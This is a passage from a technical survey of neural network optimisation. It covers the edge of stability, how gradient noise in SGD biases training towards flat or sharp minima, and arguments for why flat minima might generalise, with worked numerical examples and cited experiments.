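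With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the limit of 200. The weights then oscillated along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic the run would have diverged, but here the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, a regime called the edge of stability.

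Cohen and colleagues found the same behaviour in eleven small architectures, with both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They also found it in standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 and in a Transformer trained on WikiText-2, a small text dataset. When they trained a VGG network with steps small enough to follow the continuous path of steepest descent, its sharpness rose from about 6 to about 2,228. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would have required a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps.

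Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, it usually drops late in training because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as the predictions become confident.

Changing the step size partway through a run shows that the limit is holding the sharpness down. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at the edge, the sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained networks to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, and in some runs halved the step size just as the sharpness reached 2/η. The sharpness then rose to the new limit, 4/η. Compared with these runs, those left at the edge reduced the loss faster on unusual and mislabelled images, and more slowly on typical images and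 those near the boundary between the classes. So the limit affects which examples the network learns first, although the effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

### How gradient descent avoids diverging

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* why the run does not diverge. Let S be the sharpness, x the displacement along the top eigenvector, and y = S − 2/η the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the limit. The process has four stages.

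1. While x is small, each step raises y by about ηα. The number α is −∇L·∇S, which is positive when moving downhill on the loss also increases the sharpness.
2. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, which equals −(1 + ηy). Once y is positive, x alternates in sign and grows.
3. When x is large, the quadratic approximation fails because it treats S as constant. The oscillation adds about ½S·x² to the loss, and this amount is smaller where S is smaller. The gradient therefore contains an extra term, ½x²·∇S, which comes from the cubic part of the loss and pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The change in y per step becomes η(α − ½βx²), where β = ‖∇S‖². The sharpness starts to fall once x² exceeds 2α/β.
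4. When y becomes negative, the oscillation dies down, and the sharpness begins to rise again.

The third stage is easy to check in the two-weight model. If r = w1·w2 − 1 is the current error, one step multiplies w1² − w2² by exactly 1 − η²r². An error of either sign, if it is not too large, therefore moves the weights along the valley towards its flattest point, where they are equal. With η = 0.5, a run from (2.2, 0.5) starts beside a minimum of sharpness 5. The loss rises from 0.005 to about 0.44 in seven steps. By then the weights have moved to a flatter part of the valley, and they converge to about (1.59, 0.63), where the sharpness is 2.9. In the run from (10, 0.101), the error grows so fast that 1 − η²r² soon falls below −1, and the weights become more unequal.

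Training a real network keeps pushing the sharpness up, so the cycle repeats. Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent approximately minimises the training loss subject to the constraint S ≤ 2/η, while oscillating around that constrained path. (Later work on "central flows" approximates the path with the oscillations averaged out.) Their theorem covers a limited number of steps and assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the limit. In experiments with small image networks and a two-layer Transformer, their equations closely predicted the loss and sharpness. When several eigenvalues reached the limit, the motion became much more erratic.

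The explanation assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. Litman approaches this gap with an identity that holds for any run of gradient descent. The average curvature along the steps, with each step weighted by its squared length, is 2/η − 2(L₀ − L_K)/E, where L₀ and L_K are the losses at the start and after K steps, and E is the sum of the squared step lengths. Since the loss can fall by only a finite amount, this average must approach 2/η if E grows without bound.

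But E need not keep growing. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from (2, 2) with η = 0.1 converges to a minimum of sharpness 2, far below the limit of 20, because its steps shrink too quickly. The identity shows what the curvature must approach if the weights keep moving, but it doesn't explain why networks become sharper as they learn.

### Why SGD settles lower

Under SGD the sharpness behaves less simply. Cohen and colleagues found that it does not always settle, and that small batches keep it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified another quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness:

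E[g_Bᵀ·H_B·g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch B, and E is the average over batches. The formula measures how strongly each batch's loss curves along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches with large gradients. At the earlier minimum, where the two examples have curvatures of 0 and 4, the ordinary sharpness is 2, below the limit of 2.5. The flat example has no gradient and so gets no weight, which makes the batch sharpness 4 for batches of one. This is above the limit, so batch sharpness correctly predicts that SGD will leave the minimum.

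Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and various step and batch sizes. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for every batch size, while ordinary sharpness levelled off below 2/η, and further below it for smaller batches. When they increased the step size or reduced the batch size during training, the loss spiked and batch sharpness returned to 2/η, although ordinary sharpness had been below both the old and new values of 2/η. This is good evidence that ordinary sharpness did not constrain these runs.

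A value near 2/η is not enough to show that curvature is limiting training. SGD with a fixed step size η oscillates even on a quadratic loss with low curvature, because different batches have different minima. Andreyev and Beneventano show that a related ratio, which uses the full Hessian, is then close to 2/η whatever the curvature. Raising the step size during training helps distinguish the two cases. Harmless oscillations become somewhat wider, but if curvature is limiting training, the weights move to another region.

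Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend self-stabilisation to predict how far below 2/η the ordinary sharpness settles:

gap = ηβσ_u²/(4α)

As before, η is the step size, α measures how strongly descent on the loss raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. Here β excludes the part of ∇S along the top eigenvector. σ_u² is the variance of the batch gradient along that eigenvector.

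This derivation assumes that α and β stay constant. For the sharpness to stay constant too, the mean of x² must equal 2α/β, as in gradient descent. Gradient noise adds η²σ_u² to that mean at every step, so the rest of the update has to shrink x slightly, which requires y to be negative. Setting (1 + ηy)²·(2α/β) + η²σ_u² equal to 2α/β and dropping the y² term gives y = −ηβσ_u²/(4α). The derivation also treats the fluctuations of x² and y as uncorrelated, which Liao and colleagues checked separately.

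They tested the prediction on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, mainly with the fully connected network that Cohen and colleagues had used. At η = 0.01, where the limit is 200, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with the full batch and about 131 with batches of 50. The gap should be inversely proportional to the batch size, because σ_u² should be. In the fully connected network, the gap fell somewhat faster, as the batch size to the power −1.27.

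The absolute size of the gap remains untested because α is hard to measure. The formula requires the value of α on a smooth reference path, and α was often negative when measured at the oscillating weights. How the gap depends on the step size η is also unclear. If the other quantities stayed fixed, the gap would be proportional to η, but with batches of 200 it shrank from 4.27 to 2.29 as η rose from 0.005 to 0.02. Liao and colleagues attribute this to changes in α and β.

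Two of Andreyev and Beneventano's findings are hard to reconcile with the formula. The gap did not follow a power of the batch size across their architectures and step sizes. And when they added Gaussian noise to the gradient in full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness still rose to 2/η, as it does without noise. It settled lower only when they randomly reweighted the training examples, which varies both the gradient and the curvature from step to step. The formula contains only the variance of the gradient, so it may leave out part of the cause.

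Measurements of batch sharpness do not fully agree. With batches of 100, Liao and colleagues measured about 183, below both the limit of 200 and the ordinary sharpness in that run. They computed the curvature ratio for each batch and then averaged the ratios, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano divided one average by another. This may explain some of the difference.

Not every network reaches the edge of stability. When Liao and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with cross-entropy, the sharpness peaked at around 95 and then fell to about 15, with almost no difference between batch sizes.

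None of these experiments establishes whether large language models are pretrained at an edge of stability. The Transformers that showed the effect were small and trained with full-batch gradient descent. Andreyev and Beneventano tested only image classification, without momentum or Adam. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) shows an unstable loss curve from pretraining LLaMA, a large language model, with a variant of Adam, but reports no sharpness measurements for that run. Loss spikes are weak evidence by themselves, since an unlucky batch or insufficient numerical precision can also cause them.

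### An upper limit on sharpness

Stability rules out some minima but does not favour the flattest of those that remain. In the two-weight model with η = 0.5, gradient descent can stay at any minimum with positive weights where w1 is between about 0.52 and 1.93. If it starts close to one of these minima, it converges nearby. The factor 1 − η²r² is then almost exactly 1, so the weights hardly move along the valley towards (1, 1), the flattest of these minima. In networks that train at the edge of stability, progressive sharpening moves the weights towards sharper regions, so training tends to finish near the greatest sharpness that the step size allows. Reducing the step size allows the sharpness to increase further.

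Gradient descent can keep moving towards flatter minima if the oscillation does not die out. *Understanding Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) analyses cases of this kind, including a version of gradient descent that divides each gradient by its length, so that the steps do not shrink near a minimum. The weights keep jumping across the valley and gradually move along it towards lower sharpness. Ordinary gradient descent loses this effect as it converges.

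Random noise could have the same effect if it persists. Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, point out that, with squared error, the noise from random batches vanishes when the network fits every example exactly. They study training in which the weights are random, so noise remains even at an exact fit. This noise also lowers the limit on sharpness, to roughly half of 2/η when each step uses a single random draw of the weights.

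## Where gradient noise pushes SGD

Since stability alone does not favour the flattest minima, explanations of why SGD might reach them usually rely on gradient noise. In one account, the noise pushes SGD out of sharp basins and into flatter ones. In another, SGD drifts slowly along a connected set of equally good minima. A third models SGD as noiseless descent on a slightly different loss. These accounts make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about where SGD ends up.

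All of them use the covariance matrix C of the gradient on a single random example, which describes the noise's size and directions. The noise on a batch of B examples has covariance of about C/B. With squared error, the gradient on example i is r_i·g_i, where r_i is the network's error on that example and g_i, as before, is the gradient of its output. At an interpolating minimum every r_i is zero, so there is no noise. Any account in which noise keeps acting there must therefore include something that sustains the noise.

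### Escape from sharp basins

*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) approximates SGD by a continuous process in which the weights move down the loss gradient with random noise added. The step size η and batch size B enter the equation for this process only through the ratio η/B. Two runs with the same ratio should therefore follow similar paths, as long as the steps are small and the batches are neither tiny nor a large part of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 network trained with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 128 had nearly the same learning curve as one trained with a step size of 0.005 and batches of 640. The match broke down when both settings were multiplied by a large enough factor, and it was worse with a smaller training set.

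To compare two basins, A and B, they assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that SGD runs long enough to reach equilibrium. The probabilities of finding it in each basin then have the ratio

p_A/p_B = √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp((L_B − L_A)/τ)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians at the two minima, L_A and L_B are the losses there, and τ is proportional to η/B. Suppose the losses are equal and there are ten directions, with curvature 1 in basin A and 4 in basin B. The square root is then 4⁵, so SGD is 1,024 times as likely to be in the flatter basin.

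When the minima have different losses, a larger η/B makes their depth matter less and their width matter more. When their losses are equal, η/B drops out of the formula. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) similarly concludes that, under this kind of noise, the ratio determines how quickly SGD approaches equilibrium but not where it ends up in the long run. On this account, a large-batch run would end at a sharp minimum because training stopped before SGD had time to escape.

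Real training probably never reaches this equilibrium. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) note in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that the number of steps needed to jump between basins should generally grow exponentially with 1/η. Huang and Deng point out that real gradient noise varies with direction and position, so an equilibrium of this form need not exist. Where it does, SGD resembles approximate Bayesian sampling (discussed in a later section). The formula also requires isolated minima, because the determinant of the Hessian is zero when the minima form a connected valley, as in the two-weight model.

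Jastrzębski and colleagues also calculate how far SGD's loss stays above the minimum, on average, in a single quadratic bowl. This excess loss is η/(4B)·tr(C), which becomes η/(4B)·tr(H) under their assumption that C equals the Hessian H. For a given excess loss, a larger η/B therefore goes with a smaller trace. But this gives no reason for SGD to end in a flat bowl rather than at a higher loss in a sharp one. Curvature enters only through the assumption that C = H, which fails at an interpolating minimum with squared error, where C is zero and H is not. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) concluded from numerical tests that the relation may not hold outside the special case C = H.

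The experiments fit the prediction better than its assumptions suggest they should. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on FashionMNIST with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1 and batches of 25 to 1,000, and kept those that reached about 100% training accuracy. Networks trained with a larger η/B had a smaller largest eigenvalue and better validation accuracy. But the stability limits also predict lower sharpness in these conditions, without any jumps between basins. The networks also used batch normalisation, which, like weight normalisation, makes the loss look flatter as the weights grow. Some of the difference in sharpness may therefore reflect only the size of the weights.

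### The direction of the noise

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study the shape of the noise instead of its size. They show that if SGD starts at a minimum, the loss rises on average by about ½t·tr(HΣ) over a short time t, where Σ is the covariance of the noise.

tr(HΣ) can be very different for two noises of the same total strength. Of the two minima from the section on measuring flatness, the first has one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of zero, and the second has 100 eigenvalues of 1. If noise with a total variance of 1 spreads evenly over all directions, tr(HΣ) is 0.1 at the first minimum and 1 at the second. If Σ is instead proportional to H, with the same total variance, tr(HΣ) is 10 at the first and still 1 at the second. Noise proportional to the curvature therefore makes the minimum with the steep direction easier to leave.

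However, noise can raise the loss without pushing SGD out of a minimum. Even in a bowl with no way out, the loss rises until it levels off. The average rise sets an upper limit on the chance of reaching a given height, so a small average rise makes escape unlikely, but a large one does not guarantee it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the noise aligns with the curvature in networks with one hidden layer and a fixed output layer. For the proof, they clip the output just short of the labels 0 and 1, which keeps the noise from vanishing. They also tested this on a small convolutional network with 11,330 parameters, using a training set of 1,000 correctly labelled FashionMNIST images and 200 with random labels. After 3,000 steps of gradient descent, the network fitted all 1,200 images. Training then continued from that point with several kinds of noise.

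SGD left this minimum for a flatter one with better test accuracy, and so did gradient descent with artificial noise along the steepest directions of the Hessian. Gradient descent with equally strong noise spread over all directions stayed there. This is good evidence that the direction of the noise matters, and agrees with Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that plain Gaussian noise does not lower the sharpness at which training settles.

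It is less clear that these runs jumped over a barrier. SGD may have left because the minimum was stable for gradient descent but not for SGD, as in the earlier FashionMNIST experiment. The runs with artificial noise could have moved along a connected valley, because noise shaped like the Hessian causes that kind of movement.

### Drift along a valley

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, maintain the gradient noise by changing the labels. At each step, label-noise SGD adds a new random error with mean zero and variance σ² to the label of every example it uses. No setting of the weights can fit labels that keep changing, so SGD keeps moving even at a minimum that fits the original labels exactly.

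The drift arises in four steps.

1. A label error ε on example i pushes the weights along g_i, the direction that changes the network's output on that example. At an interpolating minimum the covariance of these pushes is proportional to the Hessian, so they act across the valley and not along it.
2. The loss pulls the weights back towards the valley floor. In steeper directions both the pushes and the pull are stronger. For small steps the two effects balance, and the weights fluctuate with the same variance, about ησ²/(2B), in every curved direction.
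3. These fluctuations raise the average training loss by about ησ²/(4B)·tr(H). The rise is smaller where the valley is wider.
4. Averaged over the fluctuations, the gradient therefore has a small component along the valley, towards lower trace. Nothing pulls the weights back in that direction, so the small movements add up.

The force in the last step comes from the cubic part of the loss, as it does in self-stabilisation at the edge of stability, but here random labels drive the oscillation instead of an instability. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the fluctuations settle within about 1/η steps, while SGD takes about 1/η² steps to move a noticeable distance along the valley.

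In the two-weight model, the drift has an exact formula. If r = w1·w2 − 1 is the error on the true label, each step multiplies w1² − w2² by 1 − η²(r − ε)². The label noise ε keeps this factor below 1 even on the valley floor, where the weights would otherwise stop moving. Suppose η = 0.1, ε is +0.5 or −0.5 at random, and the run starts at (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is 4.25. After 1,000 steps, w1² − w2² has fallen from 3.75 to about 0.2, and the weights are jittering around a point with sharpness close to 2, the lowest possible value. Apart from the jitter, the network computes f(x) = x throughout, so the drift to the flattest minimum does not improve its predictions.

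In other networks, moving along the valley can change the outputs between and beyond the training points. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points with one input and one output. Ordinary SGD fitted the points with a different jagged curve for each initialisation. With label noise, the networks first fitted the points and then slowly straightened the curve between them. Blanc and colleagues prove, for one class of these networks, that a curve cannot be a local minimum of the trace if it switches between bending up and bending down more often than the data require.

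The general theorem covers networks of any shape with smooth outputs, trained with squared error. A point with zero training error attracts label-noise SGD if and only if it is a local minimum, among such points, of the average of ‖g_i‖², which equals the trace of the Hessian there. However, the analysis covers too few steps to show that SGD moves an appreciable distance.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extends the analysis to long runs. It proves that label-noise SGD, started near a minimum, comes close to a point where the gradient of L + λR is almost zero. Here λ = ησ²/B, and R is the sum of −log(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian. For small step sizes each term is about h/4, so R is about a quarter of the trace. Larger steps penalise large eigenvalues disproportionately. At η = 0.1, one eigenvalue of 10 adds 3.47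 to R, while ten eigenvalues of 1 add 2.56, although the trace is the same. As η approaches 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue dominates R. The measure of flatness that label-noise SGD reduces therefore depends on the step size. The theorem does not guarantee that SGD reaches the flattest minimum, because the gradient of L + λR can also be almost zero at other points.

Damian, Ma and Lee tested label noise on ResNet18, a standard image network, starting from two solutions that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images but predicted badly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had a test accuracy of 48% because they had first trained the network to memorise random labels. They then continued training from each solution, flipping each label with probability 0.2. The trace of the Hessian fell and test accuracy rose in both cases. The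 first solution matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it.

They argue that ordinary SGD, without label noise, would have stayed at both solutions. Yet in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, SGD left a solution with 100% training accuracy. A network can classify every training image correctly and still have some loss, and any remaining loss leaves some gradient noise. If the minimum is also linearly unstable, even a tiny displacement from it grows.

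### From label noise to ordinary SGD

Ordinary SGD can have label noise without anyone adding it. Blanc and colleagues point out that adding label noise is equivalent to running ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each input twice, once with its label slightly too high and once slightly too low. More generally, when a network cannot fit all its data, errors remain at the minimum, so the gradient noise does too. Their argument may carry over to such cases, but they don't prove it.

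The errors in real data need not produce noise shaped like the Hessian. Li and colleagues derive the limiting motion for any noise covariance, assuming small steps and a smooth valley whose floor has a fixed number of dimensions. In general, this motion includes both a drift and random wandering along the valley. Damian, Ma and Lee show that for other kinds of noise, the weights given to different curvature directions can change as SGD moves, so there may be no single function that it lowers. They construct an example in which ordinary SGD cycles forever, which would be impossible if it only ever moved to flatter minima. In their 2025 summary of the field, Wu and colleagues also limit the trace result to label-noise SGD, since for SGD in general the penalty also depends on the noise covariance.

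### Small steps as a modified loss

Smith, Dherin, Barrett and De (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a penalty from SGD's finite step size. In the simplest case, full-batch gradient descent, each step is straight, while the continuous path of steepest descent bends. Following the continuous path on a loss F for a time η moves the weights by about −η∇F + ½η²·∇²F·∇F. To match the gradient descent step −η∇L, F has to be L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², because the gradient of the added term cancels the second-order part.

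For SGD, they average over the random order of the batches in one pass through the data. With small steps, SGD then approximately follows the continuous path on

L + (η/4)·E‖∇L_B‖²

where L_B is the loss on a batch and E is the average over batches. The mean squared batch gradient is the sum of ‖∇L‖² and the variance of the gradient noise, which is about tr(C)/B. At a minimum ∇L is zero and only the variance remains. The penalty therefore favours minima at which the gradients of different batches fluctuate little.

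Those fluctuations are zero at every interpolating minimum, so the penalty does not distinguish between such minima. It can still affect which one SGD approaches, because it acts before SGD reaches a minimum. If the network has a single output and the labels contain noise of variance σ² that it cannot fit, the penalty becomes ησ²/(4B)·tr(H). Label-noise SGD with small steps also lowers this quantity, so here the modified loss and the drift lead to the same minima.

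They need not agree elsewhere. No modified loss can describe the endless cycle that Damian, Ma and Lee constructed. The derivation also drops higher powers of η and covers one pass through the data at a time. Drifting along the valley takes many passes, and the resulting errors can accumulate over them.

### When small fluctuations mean a sharp minimum

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, use the modified loss to challenge the idea that SGD prefers flat minima at all. They measure sharpness by the trace. With several outputs, the trace is a sum T_1 + T_2 + …, where T_j is the curvature contributed by output j. If the errors that remain at the minimum are independent noise with variance σ_j² on output j, the gradient fluctuation for batches of one is

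σ_1²·T_1 + σ_2²·T_2 + …

When every output has the same noise variance, minimising this sum also minimises the trace. When the variances differ, SGD can reduce the fluctuation by lowering curvature on a noisier output, even if that raises it on a less noisy one. The earlier theorems on label noise were for a single output, where this trade-off is impossible.

Xu and colleagues work this out in a deep linear network, a product of weight matrices f(x) = W_D···W_1·x, trained with squared error on labels y = Vx + ε, where V is the map to learn and ε is the noise. Many choices of the weight matrices multiply to V, and some are arbitrarily sharp.

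Suppose a two-layer linear network is trained to copy two independent inputs, each with variance 1, to its two outputs. The noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and 0.1 on the second. If the first layer multiplies the two inputs by a and b, and the second divides by a and b, the network copies its inputs exactly for any nonzero a and b. The flattest solution has a = b = 1, but the gradient fluctuates least at about a = 1.19 and b = 0.38.

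| | Flattest solution | Smallest fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature from the noisy output | 4.00 | 2.97 |
| Curvature from the quiet output | 4.00 | 15.76 |
| Trace | 8.00 | 18.73 |
| Gradient fluctuation | 4.04 | 3.13 |

A small b weakens the signal from the second hidden unit, so errors on the noisy output cause smaller updates to the weight between that unit and the noisy output. To keep the product right, the weight from the unit to the quiet output has to be large. This makes the loss steep there, but the quiet output has little noise, so the steepness causes little fluctuation. If the quiet output's noise falls to 0.01, the trace at the preferred solution rises to about 146, while the trace at the flattest solution is still 8.

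The theorem of Xu and colleagues gives the sharpness for any depth. As the step size tends to zero, all the minima that the modified loss favours have the same Hessian eigenvalues, whatever the starting point. The input covariance, the map V, the depth and the label noise determine these eigenvalues. The minima are the flattest available when the label noise is equal across outputs, but their sharpness can grow without bound as the noise becomes more unequal. Whether training appears to flatten or sharpen the loss therefore depends partly on where it starts, since the sharpness has to rise if it begins below its final value.

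Xu and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks with SGD. The networks approached the flattest solution under equal noise and became much sharper under unequal noise. When the researchers switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent during a run, the sharpening stopped. This sharpening therefore differs from progressive sharpening at the edge of stability, which needs no batch noise.

Xu and colleagues then tried two-layer ReLU networks, recurrent networks and a small transformer, mostly on synthetic data, and also trained a ReLU network on MNIST with noise added to the labels. In all of them, more unequal noise gave sharper solutions. But the tests did not isolate inequality from the total amount of noise. In the ReLU test on synthetic data, for instance, the noise levels were 3 and 3 in the equal condition but 3 and 0.03 in the unequal one. Less total noise could weaken the push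 towards flatness, however it is distributed. They report the switch to gradient descent only for linear networks, where their theory already applies.

The "arbitrarily sharp" result also holds only in the limit of small steps. In the example with noise of 1 and 0.01, the largest eigenvalue at the preferred solution is about 72, so even full-batch gradient descent could not stay there with a step size above about 0.028. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens at larger step sizes, and suggest that the bias towards sharp solutions might weaken. They also assume that SGD minimises the modified loss in the long run, but Damian, Ma and Lee's cycle is a counterexample.

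Even so, the model is a clear counterexample to the general claim that gradient noise favours flat minima. It gives no evidence that sharp solutions predict worse, because every minimum in the copying example computes the same function. Whether the effect matters in practice depends on how unequal the noise is in real data. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may be very unequal in language modelling, where some words are much easier to predict than others, but they did not measure this.

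### Training without batch noise

If the effect of noise amounts to a penalty, adding the penalty directly should make the noise unnecessary. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. Plain full-batch training did clearly worse than SGD. Its test accuracy became comparable to that of well-tuned SGD after they added an explicit penalty on the size of the gradients and made other changes, such as training for longer and clipping gradients to cap the length of each step.

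These networks can therefore generalise well without random batches or random jumps out of sharp basins. Noise may still supply the bias in ordinary SGD, since the penalty was designed to imitate the noise's average effect. The result also does not establish that flatness caused the improvement. The penalty acts on gradients, which in Xu and colleagues' model can favour a sharper minimum. Longer training and clipping also contributed to the final accuracy.

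## Why a flat solution might predict well

Researchers have argued that flat solutions should predict new data well, using anything from a rough picture of the loss to theorems that give numerical guarantees. All of these arguments need some premise besides flatness.

### The shifted landscape

A test set from the same source as the training data gives a slightly different loss. A common picture, which *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* helped to spread, shows the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the copy shifts a distance δ in a direction with curvature h, the loss at the trained weights rises by about ½hδ². The same shift therefore raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

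But the shift need not be the same at both minima. In the two-weight model, suppose the test data consist of the point x = 1 with label 1.1 instead of 1. The test loss is then ½(w1·w2 − 1.1)². The floors of the training and test valleys are about 0.07 apart at (1, 1) but only about 0.01 apart at (10, 0.1). The smaller shift exactly offsets the steeper slope, so the test loss is 0.005 at both minima.

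The same thing happens in linear regression with more examples than weights. There the picture is nearly right, because the training and test losses are quadratics with almost the same Hessian. But the data determine the weights most precisely in the steep directions, so noise in the labels moves the minimum least in those directions. If the loss is half the squared error, the noise has variance s² and there are n examples, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian adds about s²/(2n) to the expected test loss, whatever the eigenvalue.

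In a network with more parameters than examples, the test loss may not resemble the training loss at all. For example, adding wrongly labelled test images to the training set can produce a solution with almost no loss on the original training examples and a high test loss. If that solution is flat, the training loss is also low everywhere nearby, so shifting it slightly could not produce the high test loss. The argument that flat solutions predict well assumes that the two losses are similar near the solution, which is much of what an explanation of generalisation has to establish.

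### Fewer digits per weight

An older argument concerns the amount of information in the weights. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data minimises the combined length of a description of the model and a description of its errors. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who knows the inputs and the right answers, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and its error on each example, and the receiver uses both to work out the answers. Sending the weights saves nothing if the network has only memorised the answers, but if the weights take far fewer bits than the answers, the network must have found some regularity in the data.

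Flatness determines how precisely the sender must specify the weights. A small rounding error spoils the fit at a sharp minimum, whereas a few digits may be enough at a flat one. Each decimal digit the sender drops from a weight saves about 3.3 bits.

Hinton and van Camp add Gaussian noise to every weight and adjust the amount of noise during training. Let P be the distribution of weights that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, and Q the distribution of the noisy weights after training. They show that the cost of sending the weights is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q:

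KL(Q‖P) = the average, over weights w drawn from Q, of log(Q(w)/P(w))

The penalty is large if Q is much narrower than P, or if Q lies far from where P puts most of its probability. Flatness allows a wider Q, so it reduces only the part of the penalty that comes from narrowness.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a network with 521 weights, which they trained on 105 examples to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. On 420 other molecules, the network's squared error was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the average. Without the penalty the figure was 0.967, and with an ordinary penalty on large weights it was 0.317. However, the solution with the shortest description had almost no information in its weights and did no better than guessing the average. They avoided this solution by introducing the penalty gradually, and called it "a serious embarrassment" for the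 principle or for their way of describing the weights.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), turned the argument into a training method called flat minimum search, which they developed further in *Flat Minima* (1997). The method surrounds the current weights with a box. Each weight w_i may vary by up to its own tolerance Δ_i, and the training error must stay below a fixed level for every combination of allowed changes. Apart from a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is

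B = −Σ log Δ_i

so the largest box gives the shortest description. Training then minimises the training error plus a multiple of B.

Finding the largest box exactly would be impractical, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber estimate the tolerances from how strongly the network's outputs respond to each weight. They also require that moving any weight by its full tolerance change the outputs by the same amount. Reducing B by gradient descent requires second derivatives, but an efficient way of computing them keeps the computation per step proportional to that of ordinary training.

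In one experiment, networks were trained to classify points in the plane by whether their x-coordinate was positive, using 200 noisy examples. Because of the noise, no method could have an error rate below 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the usual way averaged 1.22 percentage points above this limit, and ten trained with flat minimum search averaged 0.08. The search had switched off all but one hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant coordinate. In another experiment, where the task was to predict the German stock index using between 24 and 320 training examples, the method scored up to 63% better than its best competitor.

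These results are good evidence that the penalty helped small networks trained on little data. They are weaker evidence that flatness itself helped, because the search also removed units and connections, which can reduce over-fitting on its own. The results also do not cover ordinary SGD, which has no such penalty.

The box also behaves differently from sharpness when we rescale the weights. In the two-weight model, if the output may change by at most a small amount t, the best tolerances are t/(2·w2) for w1 and t/(2·w1) for w2. Their product is t²/4 at every minimum, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) need the same number of bits. But if a ReLU unit has more incoming than outgoing weights, scaling up the incoming ones and scaling down the outgoing ones enlarges the box without changing the function. B can then fall without limit, because it depends on the precision of the weights but not their size.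 Hinton and van Camp's measure includes size, but it requires choosing P. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber consider it an advantage that their method needs no good prior over the weights, but their argument still assumes that weights which model the true relationship well do not all need exact values.

### Width as Bayesian evidence

A related argument comes from Bayesian statistics. The evidence is the integral, over all weights θ, of the prior density p(θ) times p(data | θ), the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the training labels. It is the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the labels before it is fitted to them. Honkela and Valpola (2004) explain in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* that Hinton and van Camp's description length also gives a lower bound on the evidence, so a short description implies high evidence.

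The integral is usually intractable. The Laplace approximation replaces the product around one optimum θ* with a Gaussian peak, which for d weights gives

log evidence ≈ log p(data | θ*) + log p(θ*) + (d/2)·log 2π − ½·Σ log λ_i

Here the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of −log[p(data | θ)·p(θ)], which is the loss summed over all examples plus a term from the prior. The width of the peak along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ, so each eigenvalue contributes −½ log λ to the log evidence. Making one eigenvalue 100 times as large divides the evidence by 10. If two minima fit equally well and have the same prior density, more of the posterior probability lies around the flatter one. Flatness here depends on the product of the eigenvalues, not on the largest one or their sum. The formula fails if any eigenvalue is zero, a problem discussed in a later section.

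The evidence is linked to prediction even without the shifted-landscape picture. It equals the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each label after learning from the labels before it, so a model with high evidence has predicted well, on average, as it worked through the training set. But these predictions average over many networks, and the early predictions were made with almost no data, so high evidence does not guarantee that one particular network will do well after training on the whole set. The evidence also depends on the prior, and a poor choice of prior can favour a wide region of bad solutions.

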